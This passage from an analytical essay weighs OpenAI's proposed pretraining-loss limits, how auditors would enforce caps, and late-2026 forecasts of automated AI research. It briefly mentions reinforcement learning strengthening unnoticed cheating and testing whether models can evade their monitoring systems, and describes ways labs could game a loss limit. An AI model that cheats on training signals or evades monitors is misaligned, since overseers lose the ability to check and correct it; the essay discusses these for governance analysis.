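OpenAI's proposal would limit the models themselves. In the 22 November post that published the company's loss record, Pachocki also proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki chose this measure because, he argues, most other methods in AI use the intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, so progress in prediction should reveal progress in the underlying ability.

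In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that agreeing to common limits would be "very wise" and would help ensure safety and control. Cotra, of METR, was glad that OpenAI had published its figures, and called perplexity a natural measure to limit under many possible agreements.

A loss limit is attractive because it applies however a lab lowers its pretraining loss, whether with more chips, better algorithms or a thousand times as many AI researchers. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who considers loss a much better basis for limits than compute because so much of the acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

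Choosing a limit on loss would be difficult because nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach, and loss does not translate directly into particular abilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about superintelligence, remarked that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart. At the 2026 rate of decline that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham measured, loss falls in less than five months from 0.76, where groundbreaking mathematics began, to 0.70, where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities. Developers who wanted to stop before 0.70 would have little time to agree on a limit.

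### Objections to a loss limit

Kaplan replied to Pachocki on 4 December, welcoming the data and offering to work on shared measures, but argued that loss doesn't measure much of what makes models capable. According to Lorica, Kaplan also warned that a limit on pretraining would push labs towards more reinforcement learning and leave them time to find better training methods. OpenAI's models provide the clearest evidence for the objection about loss. The scores below, which Faisal reports, come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

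| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a low loss tends to guarantee a certain level of capability, but a higher loss doesn't rule it out. A model with a loss below the limit is therefore probably powerful, but regulators could not assume that a model above it was safe.

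Another reason for caution is that perplexity can be an unsuitable measure for choosing between models, as Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*. For example, suppose one model gives every correct token a probability of 51%. Its first choice is always right, and its loss is 0.67. Another model gives the correct token a probability of 99% in seven cases out of ten and 20% in the other three, where it ranks a wrong token first. Its first choice is wrong 30% of the time, yet its loss is only 0.49. Differences this large are unlikely between successive models from one lab, so the problem is more serious when comparing labs than when tracking one lab's progress.

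Labs might also try to game the limit. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that gives every letter Z a probability of zero. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its loss on any text with a Z in it is infinite. An auditor would notice that at once, but a lab could do something subtler. If it made a model give a probability of one in a million to one correct token in every hundred, those tokens alone would add almost 0.14 to the average loss, nearly as much as OpenAI's loss fell in a year at the 2026 rate. A lab could also change how it cuts text into tokens, or train its model to do something other than predict the next one. It may then be unclear whether the lab is gaming the limit or has found a better method.

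A loss limit would also give labs a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning. According to Faisal, Kaplan fears this would lead to smaller pretrained models with heavier and possibly less safe training afterwards. Reinforcement learning can strengthen cheating that the developers failed to notice. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for further training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. They think these AI researchers could then probably build even smarter AI despite the limit. If so, a loss limit would not prevent a software explosion, because AI systems could keep improving AI through reinforcement learning alone.

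Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic said it preferred tests of capability but didn't name one. Kaplan replied by naming three measures: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and an estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research. These cover more of what matters, but they are harder to turn into a fixed limit. For example, METR's estimates of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold, depending on the method.

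Larsen and colleagues still support the loss limit, since a flawed standard could improve over time and would slow progress in the meantime. They would like it much better if it also restricted the search for new pretraining algorithms. Otherwise labs would build up methods they had found but could not use. Someone could steal or leak these, and a lab that left the agreement could apply them all at once. A research cap has a similar weakness, because a lab could quickly move its chips back to research. In the example above, going from 15% back to 64% would more than quadruple its capabilities compute.

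### What auditors would have to see

To enforce a research cap, auditors must know how many chips a lab has and what each one is used for. Outsiders can't work this out from public information. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents of compute at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.25 million to 2.19 million, so a lab could hide several hundred thousand within the margin of error. Anthropic spent about 42% as much as OpenAI on compute in 2025, but OpenAI estimated that Anthropic's data centres had about three quarters as much power as its own.

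Cloud providers own virtually all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so auditors could compare a lab's log with the providers' bills. A lab would find it hard to falsify both. Auditors would also need a rule for counting the compute that providers use to run the labs' models for the providers' own customers. The choice of rule changes a lab's estimated compute by about 10% to 25%, and the lab may have no power to move those chips to other work.

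A loss limit would need much of the same disclosure as a research cap, although it looks easier to check. Auditors would run each model on the same secret set of text, which Larsen and colleagues think a third party could put together fairly easily. They would also have to read the training code and data to look for gaming, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities that the lab had hidden. They would have to know about every model, including those the lab never releases, and a log of chip use would reveal secret training runs.

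Labs may resist this much access, or at least refuse to let auditors publish what they see. But METR was able to publish its main conclusions about Anthropic despite the redactions. An auditor checking a cap could work under similar terms, because the public would only need to know whether the lab had stayed within it. Pachocki's post does not say who would judge whether a lab had crossed a loss limit.

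### Who would have to join

Altman points out that labs have already promised to develop safety standards under an agreement called the White House Accord. An agreement among the five American labs with the most compute would cover most of the frontier, but Epoch AI estimates that these labs probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Another company could rent a large part of the rest. It would also need researchers and methods, though a cap might persuade some researchers to join it.

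Chinese labs are a harder problem for these proposals because they are only three or four months behind American labs on most general measures. If American labs alone accepted a year's delay, Chinese labs could catch up and pass them. This would probably take longer than the gap suggests if Chinese labs have relied on training their models on the answers of American models, which would also improve more slowly.

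The two limits would also affect leading labs and followers differently. If every lab could use 15% of its chips for capabilities research, the lab with the most chips would still do the most research. Under a loss limit, the leaders would have to stop first while the others caught up. Followers therefore have more reason to accept a loss limit, and leaders have more to lose from it, although OpenAI proposed one.

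## What the compute question does to timeline forecasts

Many forecasters of advanced AI estimate how much effective compute a milestone requires, compare that with the effective compute used for today's best models, and work out how long it will take to close the gap. More chips shorten that time by allowing both larger training runs and more of the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Forecasters disagree most about how much algorithmic progress depends on those experiments.

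### From brain estimates to feedback loops

The oldest of these forecasts based the compute requirement on the human brain. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how many operations the brain performs per second and predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, by 2010. In 1999, he changed the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and future DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg used the same method and predicted the late 2020s. These dates come from a review in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

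Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors estimated how much compute it would take to train, not just run, something like a brain. Cotra also projected how much algorithms would improve and converted that improvement into an equivalent amount of training compute. The median date for transformative AI was 2050.

Davidson's 2023 takeoff model keeps this kind of requirement and adds feedback from AI to research. It splits AI research into many tasks and estimates the increase in effective compute needed for AI to go from doing 20% of them to doing all of them. Research speeds up as AI takes over more tasks, but its speed also depends on the compute available for experiments and for running the AI workers. A chip shortage therefore slows progress by limiting experiments and AI labour as well as training runs.

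With Davidson's settings, the model predicted AGI in 2040. According to a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, it predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

Compute and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson expected. With newer data, the same model gives median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a similar model from Epoch AI, gives 2034. The AI Futures Project thinks this family of forecasts has a surprisingly good record. That seems generous to Moravec, whose first date passed 16 years ago. Kurzweil's and Legg's dates have not arrived yet. Faster growth in the inputs was enough to bring the date in Davidson's model forward by about ten years, which shows how much these forecasts depend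 on growth rates.

### AI 2027 and its successor

In AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI automates all coding at the start of 2027 and by the end of that year becomes superintelligent, meaning much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the same events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the figure to about 75%, which by the same arithmetic means August 2027 to the end of 2028. They also expected growth in training compute and staff to slow, which would delay these dates unless AI's own contribution to research made up for it.

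The group's newer model, from December 2025, has three stages. In the first, AI learns to do all of a company's coding. In the second, its research taste, the ability to choose good directions and experiments and learn from the results, improves until it matches the best human researcher's. The third runs from there to superintelligence. For the coding stage, the model extrapolates METR's time horizon, the length of task AI can complete. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that nobody knows what time horizon would be long enough for this stage, and now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

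Research compute matters more at each stage. Faster coding helps a lab set up experiments, but the lab still needs chips to run them, so each further gain in coding speed helps less. Better research taste helps for longer because it gets more out of each experiment. In the model's fastest scenarios, improvements in taste alone make each doubling of capability quicker than the last. In the model, labour and compute are slight complements, with a median ρ of −0.15, within the range Davidson considers most likely.

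Simulations with a modified version of the model suggest how losing chips would slow a lab during takeoff, the period from automated research to superintelligence. They compare two labs whose stocks of chips stop growing at the same moment. One keeps all its chips, while the other keeps only a tenth and cuts experiments, AI researchers and training in proportion. The lab with fewer chips takes about six times as long to reach the same capability (80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times), so a takeoff that would have taken one year would take about six.

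The delay is less than tenfold because cutting compute tenfold slows research by less than tenfold. But the smaller lab must also train its models on a tenth of the compute, so it needs better software to reach the same capability. Suppose the cut directly slows software research fivefold, and β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, is 0.25 as in the earlier example. At each level of capability, the smaller lab then needs software about 1.7 times as good as the larger lab's. Finding it uses up more of the easy ideas, which raises the total slowdown to about 5.7-fold.

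The group's published dates have moved a long way in a year, and changes in chip supply explain little of this. In December 2025, the new model predicted full automation of coding in 2032, compared with 2027 or 2028 in the previous model, mainly because it projected less help from AI before that point. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, because AI was getting better at coding faster than they had expected.

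In November, METR's report on Anthropic caused a much larger change. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027. They define this as AI so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than stop using it. They estimate that progress at Anthropic is 1.7 times as fast with AI as it would be without it. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup this large by November.

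### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a milestone requires a million times today's effective compute, or six orders of magnitude, an arbitrary figure. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, or 1.18 orders of magnitude. Dividing 6 by 1.18 gives 5.1 years. The table shows the result for other growth rates.

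| Yearly growth in training compute | Yearly growth in efficiency | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 3-fold | 5.1 |
| 2-fold | 3-fold | 7.7 |
| 2-fold | 9-fold | 4.8 |
| 2-fold | 1.6-fold | 11.8 |
| None | 3-fold | 12.6 |
| None | 15-fold | 5.1 |

If compute growth falls to twofold a year and nothing else changes, the milestone arrives 2.6 years later. If algorithmic efficiency also starts to grow ninefold a year, which is twice the original rate in logarithmic terms, the milestone arrives slightly earlier than in the original case. The slowdown in compute delays the milestone only if algorithmic efficiency grows less than 7.5-fold a year. But the slowdown could also make algorithms improve more slowly, as in the fourth row.

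Whether algorithms could speed up depends largely on how well research labour replaces research compute. Suppose research compute also grows twofold instead of fivefold a year. After three years, the lab has 8 times its original research compute rather than 125 times, or about 6% of what it would have had. If progress is proportional to research effort and the square-root rule holds, the lab needs 16 times as much research labour to keep its old pace, and more than 60 times as much to double it. AI might supply that. But if the elasticity of substitution is 0.71, the figure from manufacturing, then even unlimited labour would give the lab only 36% of the research effort it would otherwise have had. (This assumes that labour and compute would otherwise have been in balance.)

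The fourth row follows Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). They assume that algorithmic progress depends on experiment compute and not on labour, which rules out a software explosion. Under that assumption, if compute's growth rate halves, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency eventually halves too. They conclude that growth in METR's time horizon is proportional to growth in OpenAI's R&D compute, because both grew at steady exponential rates up to 2025.

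They tested part of this theory on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each of which comes in several sizes built with nearly the same methods. The theory predicts that plotting time horizon against training compute, both on logarithmic scales, gives a straight line with the same slope for both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation, and 95% after correcting for models trained on too much or too little text. This supports the claim that more training compute lengthens time horizons, but it doesn't test the more disputed claim that labour can't speed up algorithmic progress.

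Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's spending plans, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. In their forecast, AI succeeds at month-long software tasks 50% of the time in 2033, four years later than under the simple trend. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. More distant milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown begins.

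Their dates already look late. In spring 2026, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, estimated from other benchmarks that Anthropic's Claude Mythos had a 50% time horizon of about 40 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, roughly two doublings longer. Even if each doubling took seven months, the long-run average, AI would reach month-long tasks in mid-2027. The estimate is rough, since the longest task in METR's test took 30 hours, but an error of several years seems unlikely. This suggests that some milestones will arrive before the expected slowdown can affect them. It does not refute the link between compute and time horizons, because that slowdown has not begun.

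*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the time horizon, made a less specific forecast that has held up better. It predicted that limits on compute would slow the trend somewhat and that more investment in algorithms would partly offset this. METR also expected AI to automate a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours. Todd's estimate puts Mythos at that level, and METR reported a large AI-driven speed-up at Anthropic a few months later.

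### A forecast with slower compute growth

A forecast can assume that compute growth slows and still give an early date. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that. It also assumes that AI never automates all of AI research and that the work people still do limits everything else. Even with these assumptions, the median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032.

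In this model, software efficiency grows fivefold a year at the start of 2026, so compute directly supplies only about 37% of the growth in effective compute. But most of the software growth depends on compute too, because labour has only between 12% and 35% of the weight in research and compute has the rest. Holding compute fixed would therefore reduce the growth in effective compute by far more than 37%.

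Changing labour's weight within this range barely moves the date, because automation increases labour while new chips increase compute. The date depends more on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much effective compute it takes to automate more of the work. METR thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless someone deliberately slows AI down or progress stalls. In its example of a stall, compute and staff grow more slowly and there are no new architectures or new ways to spend money productively; a slowdown in compute alone would not be enough.

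Such a slowdown is also uncertain. Epoch AI expects longer construction times to slow the growth of compute, but it has also argued that exponential growth will probably continue to 2030 across training, inference, investment, data, hardware and energy. The answer matters little for forecasts that end in 2027, because if effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a 100-fold gap closes in 1.7 years.

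### The forecasts of late 2026

Cotra's extrapolation from METR's report gives one of the earliest dates. If AI already makes researchers about ten times as fast, better AI should soon make them faster still, and they would build the next AI sooner. Cotra writes that if this acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". But Cotra considers the tenfold figure very uncertain, and AI's help would have to keep increasing just to maintain the present pace.

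In Cotra's forecast, research compute stays on its old trend and AI labour produces the acceleration. Another tenfold increase in labour would make algorithmic research 3.2 times as fast under the square-root rule, but only 1.6 times as fast if the elasticity of substitution were 0.71. The forecast could therefore overestimate progress over the next year even if it is right about the past year.

In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Todd extrapolates from different data, Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does. Todd finds that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The trend reflects everything that improved Claude over the period, including more chips, so extending it assumes that compute keeps growing.

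Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive, and most gave dates close together. Extrapolating the recent pace of progress gave July or September 2027, Anthropic's automation figures gave late 2027, and its staff's reports of their own speed-up gave mid-2028. When the group kept only the simulations of its full model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median was February 2027. Also requiring them to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May gave later dates, because it ruled out many of the simulations in which AI's contribution was growing fastest.

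The 1.7 figure comes from METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of a doubling in the pace of progress. If AI caused only 44%, as Tadepalli calculates after allowing for extra research compute, the speed-up from AI would be about 1.4-fold. The February date depends directly on the size of this speed-up, so the dispute over research compute at Anthropic affects the forecast of when AI research will be automated.

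| Forecast | Milestone | Date | What it assumes about compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues | Month-long software tasks, 50% success | 2033 | Growth slows from about 2028, and algorithms slow with it |
| METR | AI automates 99% of AI research | 2032 | Growth slows after 2029 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | Recent progress owed more to AI labour than to extra research compute |
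| Todd's extrapolation | AI research close to full automation | End of 2027 | The growth behind past automation continues |
| Cotra | Superintelligence | Within a year, if acceleration compounds | Research compute stays on its old trend |

DeepMind founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg also expect AGI soon. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis has narrowed an earlier forecast to two to three years. Legg gives a 65% chance of minimal AGI before 2028, according to a November report by the news site Digg. That is close to the date he predicted about 25 years ago by extrapolating compute. Both forecasts fall before or around the time compute growth might slow, so a slowdown would have little time to matter.

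Others expect research automation to take longer. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that the speed-ups reported by Anthropic's staff are implausibly large. If AI made every researcher seven times as fast, Greenblatt's formula implies that Anthropic would rather lose 91% of its experiment compute than its frontier models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about a similar choice, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute to keep using frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. By the same formula, that implies a speed-up of only about 1.3-fold.

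That comparison understates AI's total contribution, because GPT-5.2 was already useful, and OpenAI's researchers may gain less than Anthropic's. But asking people what they would give up is probably more informative than asking them to guess a multiple. The answers also measure how much compute AI labour is worth, which is close to the quantity timeline models need. Tadepalli adds that Google DeepMind has caught up in public models even though AI seems to have sped up its research less than Anthropic's. DeepMind might still be behind on unreleased models, and Google's large supply of chips could have made up for weaker AI labour.

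Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. Past forecasting errors are no reason to dismiss such early dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts from the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all expected slower progress than occurred. Leaders of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic, as developments they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

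Chip prices are another check on the forecasts. Todd argues in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that as AI workers become more capable, the price of compute should rise towards the value of their work. An H100 rented for about $2 an hour in spring 2026 and could run about ten workers at GPT-5's level. If AI could fully replace remote workers, Todd thinks an hour of compute could cost around $50, a typical white-collar wage. The fall in rents in November is slight evidence against the very earliest dates, although an increase in supply could also explain it.

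### When research is automated and what happens next

The date when AI research is automated is a poor guide to how fast AI will improve afterwards. Before automation, fewer chips mean smaller training runs and fewer experiments for human researchers, which delays the date. After automation, fewer chips also mean fewer AIs doing research. Lifland put the chance of getting from automated coding to superintelligence within three years at 60%, above the model's 43%, partly because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and producing chips. Another reason was that labs with abundant AI labour could choose research that needs fewer experiments.

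Two forecasts with nearly the same date can also imply different rates of progress after that date. In the worked example, annual growth of 5-fold in compute and 3-fold in efficiency closes the gap in 5.1 years, while 2-fold and 9-fold growth closes it in 4.8. If closing the gap means automating AI research, a lab in the first case then has about 3,700 times today's compute and algorithms 270 times as efficient as today's. In the second case, it has 28 times today's compute and algorithms 36,000 times as efficient.

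Both labs have the same effective compute, so they might be able to run similar numbers of AI researchers and experiments. But the lab with fewer chips has already found far more of the available improvements in algorithms. With a β of 0.25, its software would improve about 3.4 times more slowly from then on. This figure wouldn't hold if its algorithms had advanced so fast because ideas were easier to find than this β implies. A shortage of chips might therefore barely change the date of automation but still make the takeoff much slower.

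Progress in AI research may also not carry over to other work. Tadepalli points out that METR's report concerns automated AI research and provides no evidence that such research would quickly lead to superintelligence. AI might still lack data from other fields. By contrast, Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, soon after it automates AI research. Earlier in the year, Patel had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away.

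Ege Erdil, who worked on the corrected Chinchilla constants, separates the two dates more widely. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises a discussion in which Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Yet his median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo puts the chance of such an explosion before 2029 at more than 50%.

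Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who worry little about AI expect AGI soon but think it will take a long time to transform the physical world. Cotra proposes measuring takeoff by how many years of ordinary progress in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would happen in one calendar year. Chips affect this measure less directly, because progress in those fields also requires laboratories, factories and physical tests.

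In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They take automated AI research seriously but do not assume it will end in superintelligence. If a hospital needs five years to change its procedures and staff training before it can use a new AI system well, a one-year delay in building the system postpones the benefits by a year at most. If the hospital can prepare while it waits, the delay may make no difference.
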